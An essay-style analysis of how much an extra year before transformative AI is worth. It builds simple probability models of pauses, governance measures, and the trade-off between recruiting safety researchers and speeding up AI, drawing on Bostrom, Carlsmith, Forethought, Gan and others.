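Almost none of this would happen if transformative AI took an extra year because the research turned out harder than expected. Nobody would need inspectors or have a ban to evade, and no ministry would acquire new powers. Loss of credibility is a partial exception. People who forecast superhuman AI for 2027 will look foolish if it arrives in 2029, whatever the reason, and their next warning may get less attention.

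Other items on Bostrom's list apply whenever transformative AI arrives slowly, whatever the reason. The world would be exposed for longer to the misuse of existing AI and to threats, such as pandemics, that more advanced AI might help prevent. An overhang can also form without a pause if research stalls while factories keep making chips, though not if a shortage of chips causes the delay. Bostrom also mentions a recession, which a technical slowdown could cause if investors had counted on faster progress. People who feel poorer may be less willing to pay for preparation or to cooperate with other countries.

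Bostrom presents these as possibilities without estimating how likely each is. Several are unlikely to occur together, since a pause too weak to stop secret development probably hasn't created a totalitarian state. He also says a failed campaign could still do some good, for example by winning more money for safety research as an acceptable alternative to pausing.

### Restraint and concentrated power

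Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses many of the same dangers in a 2026 essay and still supports a serious effort to make restraint possible. He argues that if safety work needs more time than an unrestrained race allows, the alternative to slowing down is to accept the catastrophe.

Carlsmith worries most that international limits would concentrate power, and that badly chosen ones would give authoritarian governments an advantage. The concentration of power is worse under limits that let safety research continue. Researchers need advanced AI to study, so somebody has to decide which laboratories may keep it, and those laboratories gain an advantage over everyone else. A complete shutdown avoids this choice, but it would stop much of the research that the delay was meant to allow.

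A company that slows down on its own needs no international authority, so it creates less of this danger. But it gains only as much time as its lead provides. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that domestic regulation could slow companies within one country, at least compared with international limits.

Whether countries can slow down together depends on what each expects the other to do. In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of human extinction and otherwise leads the world. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60% and the rival otherwise leads. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10% and the world order is somewhere between those two outcomes.

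To see when a country would hold back, count extinction as 0, a world it leads as 1, a world its rival leads as x, and the shared outcome as halfway between the last two. Rushing while the rival waits is worth 0.5, and waiting together is worth

0.9 × (1 + x)/2.

If its rival waits, a country does better to wait too, unless it thinks a world led by that rival would be worth less than about a ninth of a world it led itself (x below about 0.11). But if it expects the rival to rush, rushing too looks better, since coming first is worth 0.5 and coming second at most 0.4. Mutual waiting and mutual rushing can therefore both be stable, and leaders who assume the other side will race make a race more likely. Carlsmith notes that a leader who doesn't believe in the risk may rush whatever the other side does.

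These numbers are illustrative, and they exclude the chance that the authority enforcing the slowdown becomes dangerous. If the slowdown also had a 20% chance of ending in a dictatorship worth nothing, the value of waiting together would fall by a fifth, and x would have to be above about 0.39. Carlsmith also accepts that the available forms of restraint could have downsides that outweigh their benefits, even while a serious risk of misalignment remains.

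### What changes between 2027 and 2045

Longer timelines also change who is likely to be in charge. Forethought compares three dates by which AI research might become fully automated:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | A current leading US company | Probably the United States, perhaps through a new company or a government project; a substantial chance of China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
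| Spread of AI beforehand | Limited in governments and in most industries other than software | A decade of use across the economy | Deeply built into the economy and society |
| Progress afterwards | Very fast, driven mostly by better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

Forethought tried to estimate how good the future would be in its 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios, provided that AI does not take over. The 2035 scenario came out 30–50% better than the 2027 one and 55–90% better than the 2045 one. The main danger on the shortest timeline is extreme concentration of power, because one company or government could pull far ahead before institutions could respond. The main drawback of the longest timeline is that authoritarian governments would probably have more influence.

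If these figures are spread evenly across the years, each year of delay adds 3–5% to the value of the future until 2035 and removes 4–6% after that. Longer timelines should also make a takeover less likely, since more people will have worked on preventing one. But to make up for the lower value of the future in the 2045 scenario, the chance of avoiding a takeover would have to be 1.55 to 1.9 times as high as in the 2035 scenario. If that chance were already above 65% in the 2035 scenario, even eliminating the risk of takeover would not be enough.

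Forethought calls this a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions. The ranking depends heavily on how much worse a future with more Chinese influence would be. Readers who are more worried about a few American companies holding all the power could reasonably favour 2045.

A pause would also bring only part of the 3–5% a year. In Forethought's longer scenarios, AI arrives late partly because each improvement is harder to make, which also slows progress afterwards and gives institutions more warning. A pause doesn't make the improvements harder. If a treaty postponed the 2027 scenario to 2035, the world would gain eight years, but progress after the treaty ended could be as fast as it would have been in 2027, or faster because of an overhang. AI might also have spread less widely by then if the treaty restricted its use.

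### Conditions for a useful year

An extra year that comes late, between alarming AI and transformative AI, helps on both hypotheses. It gives people more time with systems worth studying, when officials are most likely to listen. But Bostrom expects the world to become more dangerous around then, if AI just short of AGI enables more people to make biological weapons or raises the risk of war. A late pause could also be too short for slow projects, such as developing new security chips, unless those projects started before the alarm.

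An extra year also adds less preparation if people don't know it is coming. Suppose an agency needs ten months to build a secure testing facility. If governments announce a twelve-month pause, the agency can finish in time. If they announce one month and then extend it eleven times, an agency that starts only what it expects to finish will never begin. A delay caused by a technical setback has the same drawback, because nobody knows how long it will last. Researchers can still use some of the unexpected time, since a three-week experiment fits into a month.

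An extra year also adds less preparation if nobody has planned how to use it. An agency that spends eight months of a one-year delay deciding what to do and hiring people has only four months left for the work. One that already has approved designs, reserved money and trained staff could use nearly all twelve.

An extra year adds little preparation for problems that take decades to solve. Dai argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that some dangers other than AI takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a very long pause, perhaps several decades. One reply doubted that even a consensus in favour of a pause would produce more than a "speed bump". If both are right, an extra year would help with those problems mainly by making a much longer pause more feasible, for instance if governments used the year to build the monitoring it would need.

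## How can a model count preparation outside alignment research?

Laws, monitoring equipment and secure chips can all make an extra year more valuable, and a badly run pause can make it less valuable or even harmful. A model can compare these effects with alignment research by measuring each as a change in the risk of an AI catastrophe. A treaty, a software patch and a discovery about alignment can each lower that risk, although it is hard to estimate by how much. Researcher-years don't work as a common unit because nobody can say how many of them a treaty is worth.

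The probabilities in the examples are illustrative unless a named source supplies them. They show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

### From researcher-years to risk

Suppose that a year of work by one alignment researcher lowers the risk by a small amount c. If n recruits stay for the T years that are left, they lower it by cnT. In one extra year, the N researchers already in the field lower it by cN. If other preparation adds to that, the whole year lowers the risk by M × cN, where M is the year multiplier:

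M = (total risk reduction from the year) / (risk reduction from that year's alignment research).

The recruits are worth as much as the year when cnT = McN, so the corrected exchange rate is

n = M × N/T.

Setting M to 1 gives the simple rate. With 1,000 researchers and four years left, an M of 2 would raise the rate from 250 recruits to 500. This assumes recruits do nothing useful apart from research, an assumption the recruit multiplier corrects for.

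A model needs at least two variables to calculate M, because a single rate of safety progress doesn't separate alignment research from other preparation. Longterm Wiki's acceleration model, for example, has separate variables for safety and governance, which is a reason to borrow its structure but not its numbers.

### Complements and substitutes

Let technical success mean that developers know how to build a transformative system safely, and let governance success mean that governments can make every developer do so. Suppose technical success has a probability of 0.60 and governance success has a probability of 0.40, the two are independent, and an extra year adds 0.05 to each probability.

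If a good outcome requires both alignment and other preparation, the two are complements. The extra year raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 to 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.2925, a gain of 5.25 percentage points. Alignment research alone would have raised it to 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26, a gain of 2 points, so M is 5.25/2, or about 2.6.

If success in either alignment or governance is enough, the two are substitutes, and a catastrophe happens only when both fail. In this case, governance success has to mean something that works without alignment, such as keeping the dangerous system from being built. The extra year lowers the risk from 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 to 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.1925, a reduction of 4.75 percentage points. Research alone would have lowered it to 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21, a reduction of 3 points, so M is about 1.6.

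The extra year is worth roughly the same whether alignment research and governance are complements or substitutes, but research accounts for less of that value when they are complements. An alignment discovery then helps only in the 40% of cases where governance works, compared with the 60% where governance fails if they are substitutes. With a simple rate of 250 recruits, the corrected rate is about 656 for complements and 396 for substitutes.

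More generally, let t and g be the chances of technical and governance success, and let a year add a to the first and b to the second. For complements,

M = 1 + (b/a) × (t + a)/g,

and for substitutes,

M = 1 + (b/a) × (1 − t − a)/(1 − g).

Both depend heavily on b/a, the speed of progress in governance relative to research. Equal gains of 0.05 probably overstate progress in governance, since binding rules have arrived slowly. If a year adds only 0.01 to governance success, M falls to about 1.3 for complements and 1.1 for substitutes.

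A large M can also mislead. If governance success starts at 0.10 instead of 0.40, M for complements rises from 2.6 to 7.5, but the year is worth only 3.75 points instead of 5.25. M is high because research achieves little when nobody has to use the results. Anyone reporting M should therefore also give the total gain.

### Which safeguards need each other

There is a fairly good argument that alignment research and regulation are complements. Without regulation, companies can choose whether to use the safeguards that research produces. Cautious companies adopt them and slow down, while reckless ones don't. The reckless companies then attract more investment and have better AI to speed up their own research, so one of them is likely to take the lead. If this effect is strong enough, research without regulation could even increase the risk.

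The argument's weak point is its assumption that safeguards slow a company down. Long tests before release do, and so does a rule against using a new model for research until someone has checked it. But customers also want models that follow instructions and don't deceive them, so even a reckless company has a reason to adopt an alignment method that adds little delay or expense. The argument applies best to safeguards that add a lot of either and don't improve the product.

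For other dangers, governance can make up for a failure of research, or research has little to do with the outcome:

| Danger | What prevents it | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| A reckless company skips a costly alignment method | The method exists, and the company has to use it | Complements |
| A company builds a misaligned model | Training makes it safe, or a regulator stops its use in time | Substitutes |
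| A novice makes a biological weapon with AI's help | The model refuses, or a DNA supplier blocks the order | Substitutes |
| The people who control an aligned AI seize power | Laws and institutions that constrain them | Governance alone |

In the last row, alignment research contributes nothing, so M has no finite value. A model can avoid this by adding up the risk reductions before dividing. If a year removes 4.75 points of risk from misalignment, 3 of them through research, and 1 point from a seizure of power, M for the two dangers together is 5.75/3, or about 1.9.

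Misalignment itself probably involves both structures. In *Forecasting thread*, elifland (2022) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50% and divided the remaining 50% into three kinds of success: alignment turns out to be fairly easy (10%), hard technical work solves it without much help from governance (20%), or the technical work succeeds with very strong help from governance (20%). Governance is therefore essential in about half of the successes where alignment isn't easy. If the complements and substitutes examples each describe half of the risk, the year is worth 5 points, research accounts for 2.5 of them, and M is 2.

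elifland's own view of longer timelines points to a lower figure. He thought that extra time would matter most where technical work does most of the job, and he was unsure whether it would help or hurt where success depends on governance, since the companies in front might by then care less about alignment. In the model's terms, b might be close to zero even when g matters a great deal.

### Measures that help only once they work

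Adding 0.05 a year to governance success treats preparation as something that grows steadily. Many measures instead do little until they are finished. Let F(x) be the chance that a measure is ready within x years, and let v be the risk reduction it brings once it works. If transformative AI is T years away, an extra year is worth

v × [F(T + 1) − F(T)].

Suppose a measure takes between three and five years to build, with every duration in that range equally likely. Extending the time available from two years to three leaves the chance of completion at zero. Extending it from three to four raises that chance by 50 percentage points, and so does extending it from four to five. A sixth year adds nothing, because the measure is already working.

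A risk cap for AI companies might behave like this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares four ways of slowing development and favors limiting each company's risk, for example to a 1% existential risk a month, with independent assessors enforcing the limit. It adds that this option needs more preparation time than the other three and may be hard to carry out well. Suppose such a regime takes three to five years to build. In the project's worked example, the regime lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. A third year would then be worth nothing, and a fourth would be worth half of that 35-point reduction, or 17.5 points.

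People rarely know T, and their uncertainty smooths out these jumps. *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) shows how to include this uncertainty. It considers a plan that would prevent an AI catastrophe if someone finished it in time. Starting the plan n years earlier lowers the risk by roughly fn, where f is the yearly chance of the catastrophe around the time the plan is due to be finished. The head start matters only if the catastrophe would fall between the two completion dates.

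Delaying AI by a year has the same effect as starting the plan a year earlier, if the plan takes equally long either way. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive after any whole number of years from one to ten, the measure that takes three to five years has a 65% chance of being ready. An extra year raises this to 75%. If transformative AI is likely to arrive much sooner, with a 60% chance of one year, 30% of two and 10% of three, the same delay raises the measure's chance of being ready by only 5 percentage points.

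The essay's main example is a much slower plan to enhance human intelligence and then have the enhanced people solve alignment. They need 20 years before they can make progress, and the work then takes ten stages averaging two years each. If the yearly chance of catastrophe stays at 5%, starting the plan in five years instead of ten lowers the risk by only 2.3 percentage points, because the catastrophe will probably come long before the plan is finished. Even that figure is optimistic, because the essay assumes that catastrophe is certain without the plan and that the plan always works in the end.

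The formula undervalues measures that help before they are complete. If engineers have patched half of the most important software, attackers already have fewer ways in. But monitoring half of the data centres may provide much less than half the benefit of monitoring all of them, because a cheating government would use the others. A modeller therefore has to decide how much an unfinished version of each measure is worth.

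### Do short pauses do much?

People who discuss AI pauses disagree about whether the first year is worth more or less than later ones. A short pause may add little because humanity may have to solve several problems to reach a good future. Suppose there are four problems, each with an even chance of being solved without a pause, and every ten years of pause halves the chance of failing at each. If there were only one problem, the first year would add 3.3 percentage points to the chance of success and the eleventh would add 1.7. With all four, the first year adds 1.8 points and the eleventh adds 2.9, because progress on one problem is worth less while at least one of the other three will probably go wrong.

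Bostrom's model gives the opposite answer because its safety progress is fastest just after AGI becomes available. In his five-year scenario, where the risk starts at 50%, a one-year pause at that point cuts the risk from about 39% to 22%, and a ten-year pause cuts it to about 15%. The first year provides more than two thirds of the ten-year reduction in risk.

Part of the disagreement is about what the extra time is for, because a short pause suits research better than slow institutional work. The table combines technical research and governance, and both must succeed. The probability of technical success rises by 0.05 a year, and a governance measure that takes three to five years raises the probability of governance success from 0.40 to 0.50 once it takes effect.

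| Time available | Chance of a good outcome | Value of the year | Part due to research | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 3 years | 24% to 26% | 2 points | 2 points | 1.0 |
| From 3 to 4 years | 26% to 31.5% | 5.5 points | 2 points | 2.8 |
| From 4 to 5 years | 31.5% to 37.5% | 6 points | 2.25 points | 2.7 |
| From 5 to 6 years | 37.5% to 40% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 1.0 |

M therefore varies from year to year. It is close to 1 when no measure is near completion and high when several are. A short pause can help research a good deal and do almost nothing for institutions, but it can help both a great deal if the preparation started years earlier.

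### When the value turns negative

So far every change has been an improvement. The full multiplier subtracts what gets worse during the year, such as a growing stock of chips or a weakening agreement:

M = (research gain + other gains − deterioration) / research gain.

In the complements example, research contributes 2 points and everything else contributes 3.25. If deterioration subtracts more than 3.25 points, M falls below 1 and the simple rate N/T overvalues the year. If it subtracts more than 5.25 points, the year does more harm than good.

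The gain from research is especially fragile when technical and governance success are complements. Suppose research raises technical success from 0.60 to 0.65, but governance gets worse. A fall in governance success of just over 3 points, from 0.40 to about 0.37, would cancel the gain. If the two were substitutes, governance success would have to fall by almost 9 points.

An agreement to pause can also become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. At first, the rival would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its early progress by copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a rival that secretly resumed development after two years would catch up in less than six months.

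The leader then has less time to respond to cheating, so deterring it takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on assumed values for what each country gains, and Gan presents them as a scenario. They still suggest that a model shouldn't value the second year of a pause the same as the first unless something keeps the agreement stable.

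A modeller also has to decide whose risk to count. Gan finds that two domestic rules, a monthly risk ceiling and a limit on using the newest models for research, lower the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's chance if the rival keeps racing. Both rules slow the leader mainly late in the race, when AI is very capable and the rival can catch up. A regulator that counted only the risk from its own companies would conclude that the rules had reduced risk.

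The value of extra time also depends on how people use it. In Gan's model of a single company, an early pause reduces risk about twice as much if the company moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. Gan calculates that such a pause is still worthwhile almost 17 months into the 18-month takeoff. A pause in which all computing power serves customers stops being worthwhile about two months earlier, because safety knowledge grows more slowly while the current model stays just as dangerous.

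### Counting the same gain twice

Governance can lower risk directly, for instance by making companies use a safer method, and it can also provide extra time. A modeller can easily count that time twice. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring makes an agreement last almost 13 months longer. The modeller can either credit the monitoring with everything researchers achieve in those months or count the months as extra time, but shouldn't do both.

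Greenblatt describes each level of political will partly by how much time it secures, so a model that uses these plans can easily count the value of that time twice. If an expert says that moving from Plan C to Plan B would lower the risk by some number of points, that number already includes the effect of the extra one to three years. Adding the value of those years again would inflate the total.

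One way to avoid this is to estimate the direct effect of each measure with the arrival date of transformative AI held fixed, and then add the value of any time it buys. Suppose that a year is worth 5.25 points directly and has a 10% chance of leading to another year just as valuable, which has a 10% chance of leading to another, and so on. The total is

5.25/(1 − 0.10) = 5.8 points.

The addition is fairly small here, but a 50% chance of another year would double the total. That seems too optimistic, partly because agreements weaken and later years may be worth less.

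### Gains that come together

The examples multiply the chances of technical and governance success, which is correct only if the two are independent. They probably aren't, because leaders who take the danger seriously are more likely both to fund good research and to pass good laws.

In an extreme case, a single factor, such as how seriously leaders take AI risk, decides whether technical work and governance succeed. If all possible worlds are ranked by that factor, technical work might succeed in the top 60% and governance in the top 40%. Both then succeed in 40% of worlds, instead of the 24% expected if they were independent. If they are complements, more technical success alone adds nothing, because governance still fails in the additional worlds where technical work succeeds. All 5 points of the year's value come from governance, and M has no finite value. If they are substitutes, a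 catastrophe happens in the 40% of worlds where both fail. Research alone then provides all 5 points, and M is exactly 1.

The total value of the year barely depends on the correlation, but M can take almost any value. This is another reason not to rely on the ratio alone.

Correlation matters even more for someone adding up many dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over five years. They counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, a much broader category than human extinction. The experts gave each risk more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. If each chance were exactly 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% if the risks were independent and 5% if they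 always happened together. Saeri and colleagues point out that they didn't ask for this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

The categories overlap too. A biological weapon designed with AI's help could come under either "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks". The precautions lowered the first risk by about 10 points and the second by about 9, but adding these to get 19 would count some prevented attacks twice.

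### Activity is not risk reduction

A model should measure preparation by how much danger it removes, even though new laws, extra staff and signed declarations are easier to count. In the earlier example of a testing agency without the power to block releases, testing all dangerous models instead of 60% of them increased the agency's activity by two-thirds. But the share of dangerous releases it stopped rose by only 6 percentage points, from 9% to 15%.

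A model can estimate the value of each measure by multiplying a short chain of probabilities. For chip tracking, these might be the chance that the system is working in time, the chance that it detects a large diversion, and the chance that somebody acts on the finding and prevents a dangerous training run. If they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, tracking prevents 8% of the runs that would otherwise go ahead. If such runs account for 10 percentage points of the total risk, tracking reduces the risk by 0.8 points. The chain also shows where extra time would help. Another year of engineering can raise the first probability to 1 at most, which would add 0.2 points to the reduction, while a credible plan for responding to cheating might double the third and add 0.8.

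### Where the numbers could come from

Build times are the easiest inputs to estimate, because governments and companies leave records of when they started and finished. The four treaties compared earlier are a tiny sample, but they give a 25% chance that a treaty is ready within four years and a 75% chance within seven. Leaving out the comprehensive nuclear test ban, which is still not in force, would raise those figures to 33% and 100%. The estimate should therefore include unfinished projects, counting each as taking longer than the time elapsed so far.

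The records also mix the time people needed with the time they chose to take. A better estimate would separate the wait for a decision from the work that follows, because a crisis can shorten the wait far more than the work, as happened with the first test ban.

Past cases are less useful for estimating how much risk a measure removes. They can show whether an inspection caught cheating or a patch stopped an attack, but there is no data comparing how often AI takeovers happen with and without a treaty. Modellers therefore have to ask experts to estimate the reduction in risk.

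*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts study the evidence, compare their reasons and give estimates, which the organisers then combine. The same group estimates every parameter in a model, since thinking about one often helps with the next. For each parameter, experts usually give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Thinking about the extremes first makes people less overconfident. The method also uses a simulated panel of language models, which is cheap to run but could easily repeat mistakes that are common in the models' training data.

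For the year multiplier, each expert could estimate the risk of catastrophe in four cases:

| Case | What happens in the extra year | Risk in the complements example |
|---|---|---|
| A | There is no extra year | 76% |
| B | Only alignment research continues | 74% |
| C | Everything except alignment research continues | 73% |
| D | Everything continues | 70.75% |

M is then (A − D)/(A − B), which is 5.25/2 in the example. Nobody has to decide in advance whether research and governance are complements or how strongly they are correlated, because the four answers include both. The separate gains in B and C add up to 5 points, so the other 0.25 points in D come from research and governance improving together. Experts can also include whatever gets worse during the year. Cases B and C are unnatural, though, and people may find it hard to imagine diplomats stopping work while researchers continue.

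Saeri and colleagues' study suggests how such a survey might go wrong. Their experts answered anonymously in three rounds, saw one another's reasons and could change their estimates. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 17% if organisations added no new precautions, and 9% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Saeri and colleagues kept that description short because a specific budget might have anchored the answers, but acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. The 8-point reduction includes research as well as governance, so we can't infer M from it. A survey on the value of time would have to specify when the extra year comes, whether people expect it, and what they do with it.

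Even a careful survey would leave M very uncertain, because it is a ratio and the denominator is small. If experts agree that a year is worth 5.25 points but put the contribution of research between 1 and 4 points, M could be anything from 1.3 to 5.25.

Forecasts of risk by arrival date provide a rough check on the total. In 2022 elifland estimated a 60% risk of catastrophe if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, and 55% if it arrived between 2030 and 2040. Between the midpoints of those periods, the risk falls by about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly an eighth of the 5.25 in the complements example. The comparison isn't exact, because a world where AGI proves hard to build differs from one where governments delay it. But anyone who values a year at 5 points should be able to explain why their figure is so much higher than this, or why that year is unusual.

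## Does counting it change decisions about time and researchers?

Someone who has to decide something about AI this year can't wait for a better estimate of M. Often they don't need one, because every plausible value leads to the same choice. In other cases the choice depends on M, and sometimes also on a second multiplier for what recruits do outside research.

### What a recruit is worth

AI safety courses and fellowships produce other kinds of staff as well as researchers. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) argues that many people now joining AI safety organisations would do more good by bringing in others. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, on a team that gave more than $150 million to such work in 2025. One reader replied that much of this effort now goes into finding policy researchers, operations staff, managers and communications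 people.

The recruit multiplier, R, is the total risk reduction from an added recruit divided by the part that comes from that recruit's alignment research. If n recruits each do a researcher's work for the T years left, they lower the risk by R × cnT. An extra year lowers it by M × cN, so the two are equal when

n = (N/T) × (M/R).

If only research counts, and there are 1,000 researchers and four years left, a project that brings transformative AI a year closer must add 250 recruits to make up for the lost year. A year multiplier of 2.6 raises the number needed to 650 if recruits do nothing but research. If the recruit multiplier, R, is also 2.6, the number returns to 250.

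The make-up of the field gives a rough value for R. In 2025 about 600 people worked on technical safety and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. Suppose new recruits divide the same way, and people in the second group reduce risk as much as researchers do. Then every 600 new researchers come with 500 other people, and together they reduce risk as much as 1,100 researchers would, so R is about 1.83. If M is 2.6, the project must add 355 researchers, who bring about 295 people in other jobs with them.

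| | R = 1 | R = 1.83 | R = 2.6 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 0.5 | 125 | 68 | 48 | 25 |
| M = 1 | 250 | 136 | 96 | 50 |
| M = 2.6 | 650 | 355 | 250 | 130 |

M and R probably rise and fall together to some extent, since an extra year also gives the field's own lawyers and advisers more time. They differ mostly because of people outside the field. Diplomats, hospital administrators and Nvidia's engineers can all get more done in an extra year, but a fellowship programme doesn't add to their number, so their work raises M without changing R. A weakening agreement or a growing stock of chips lowers M, also without changing R.

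The course described at the start, which added 20 researchers and brought transformative AI a month closer, roughly broke even when only research was counted. If M is 2.6, the course must add 54 researchers to break even if they only do research, 30 if R is 1.83, and 11 if R is 5. Whether the charity should run it therefore depends on whether M or R is larger, and nobody has measured either.

One commenter on Bergal's post would choose a high R, arguing that very little of what safety people achieve comes from their research. The commenter thinks most of it comes from helping others understand AI and its stakes, and from building tools that help countries or companies coordinate. If research accounts for a fifth of a recruit's value, R is 5.

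Another commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI at research. If this halves the average recruit's research in the 1.83 example and changes nothing else, R rises to about 2.7. But each recruit is then worth less, so the project needs about 490 of them instead of 355. Like M, R is a ratio and can rise even when things get worse.

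The comparison also depends on training time. Bergal has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. But if transformative AI is two years away, a recruit who needs a year of training has only one year left to contribute, so it takes twice as many recruits to match an extra year as it would if they needed no training.

### Did early field-building do harm?

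The largest potential harm from recruiting people to AI safety is that some of them, or people they inspired, founded the companies now racing to build advanced AI. In a March 2026 exchange about capacity-building, one participant argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to interest people in existential risk, and thought this probably made the record so far strongly negative.

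habryka, who had criticised the buying-time proposals in 2022, thought this was plausible but not obvious. Anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it with the wider benefits, habryka argued, such as a public record of having worried about the problem for years. A third participant went further and doubted that slower AI would have bought much societal improvement. In their view, a world without the movement would have faced the same dangers more blindly and with less time to prepare usefully.

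A comparison of the two worlds makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that with the movement, researchers will have done 5,000 researcher-years of alignment work by the time transformative AI arrives. Without it, they would have done 1,000 by the same date, plus another 200 for every year that AI came later. If only research counts, the movement did harm only if it brought transformative AI forward by more than

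4,000/200 = 20 years.

Now suppose that each later year would also have brought societal preparation worth 1,600 researcher-years, as M = 2.6 implies for a field of 1,000 researchers. The threshold then falls to 4,000/1,800, or 2.2 years. If society would have managed only an eighth of that preparation because it had heard few warnings, the threshold is 10 years. Counting the movement's policy work as well would raise all of these thresholds.

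These inputs are invented, but they show which assumption the argument depends on. Few people would say the movement brought AI forward by 20 years, so anyone who thinks its record is negative has to believe that the lost years would have been useful for something besides alignment research. The third participant was therefore right to attack that assumption.

Three kinds of evidence could separate the two sides:

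- **How much the movement hastened AI.** A historian could ask who would have funded and staffed similar companies otherwise, and how far behind they would have been. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 without help from OpenAI or Anthropic, which suggests a limit on the delay. But OpenAI took the lead in scaling it up.
- **What institutions did with quiet years.** If they prepared steadily before AI became alarming, the lost years were valuable. American concern about AI barely moved before ChatGPT, and European legislators had hardly considered general-purpose models. The long search for post-quantum encryption points the other way.
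- **How many recruits would have come anyway.** In a 2023 survey by Bergal's team, 60% of 329 people in or near the field named a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four main influences on their careers.

That survey probably overstates the movement's effect. Some respondents came through the organisations whose influence it was measuring, and the funder ran it. It also can't show what respondents would have done without the programmes.

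On balance, the evidence on quiet years favours the third participant, at least for the years before ChatGPT. The movement could still have done harm if it removed several years, or if the years it removed are the last ones before transformative AI, when governments are finally paying attention. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the acceleration, because a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and both sides can cite the companies' behaviour since then.

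None of this decides whether to fund another fellowship today. So many people and so much money now go into AI that one more programme can hardly speed it up as the first companies did. Suppose that K people work on capabilities and progress is proportional to their number. One more, staying T years, brings transformative AI about T/K years closer, so a single safety recruit makes up for

(K/N) × (R/M)

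of them. With 10,000 people working on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, that is 10 if the multipliers are equal and 3.8 if M is 2.6 and R is 1.

MATS, a research mentoring programme, has about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. With these numbers, M would have to be 80 times R for the programme to do harm. No plausible multiplier changes this result, but the calculation assumes that all capabilities recruits have the same effect, and one who founds a leading AI company has a larger effect than most. habryka's test is whether a programme sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or to places that reward helping others understand what is happening. This test addresses the problem better than a headcount does.

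### Research, or work that affects time

Someone choosing a career can do research, try to gain time, or help others use the time there is. If the field has 1,000 researchers and extra time is valued only for their research, one person's year of research is worth as much as a delay of 1/1,000 of a year, or about nine hours. If extra time is worth 2.6 times as much as the research done in it (M = 2.6), a delay of just under three and a half hours is worth as much as that year of research. If extra time is worth only half as much as its research, the delay has to be about 18 hours.

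So the answer depends mostly on how long one person can delay transformative AI, which varies far more than M does. Persuading one of 30,000 capabilities researchers to take a year off delays it by about 18 minutes, which would match a year of research only if M were 30.

Changing a company's rules is far more promising. In November 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that such a rule would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if it stayed in place while AI took over more and more of its own development. Four weeks are worth about 77 years of one person's research even if M is 1. An employee who raised the chance of such a rule by 1.3 percentage points would therefore match the value of a year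 of research. If M is 2.6, raising it by half a percentage point would be enough.

Some delays add less time than they seem to. Lifland estimates that postponing a company's large initial training run by six weeks, while its other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model somewhat understates the delay. By that estimate, a campaigner who counted the postponement as six extra weeks would overvalue it more than tenfold.

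The value of M can determine whether people should work on legislation or on research. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay the same milestone by three and a half to five months. Suppose that 50 people could spend a year either doing research or campaigning for this law, and that the law would delay the milestone by four months. For campaigning to be worth as much as their research, it must raise the law's chance of passing by 30 percentage points if M is 0.5, by 15 points if M is 1, and by about 6 points if M is 2.6. If they expect to raise it by 10 points, they should campaign if M is 2.6 and do research if M is 0.5 or 1.

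People often dismiss such work before estimating its value. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that many treat a temporary delay as worthless. Grace also points out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. For example, the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. This example doesn't make restraint look good, but it shows that societies can hold back a technology despite economic pressure to develop it. Grace had no firm view on whether people should try to slow AI, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

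The value of work that helps others use time doesn't depend on M. Suppose a safeguard would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point once it works, and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. Finishing the safeguard a week sooner helps only if AI arrives in that week, a 1 in 520 chance. The expected gain is about 0.002 percentage points, the same as one researcher contributes in a year if 1,000 researchers together lower the risk by two points in that year.

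A lawyer who settles the definition of a reportable AI incident a month early could therefore do as much good as four researchers, if the reporting system is worth a point. This kind of work also keeps its value if extra time turns out to be harmful, so someone who believes a pause would mostly help less careful developers can still want the safeguard ready sooner.

### Four arguments for pacing

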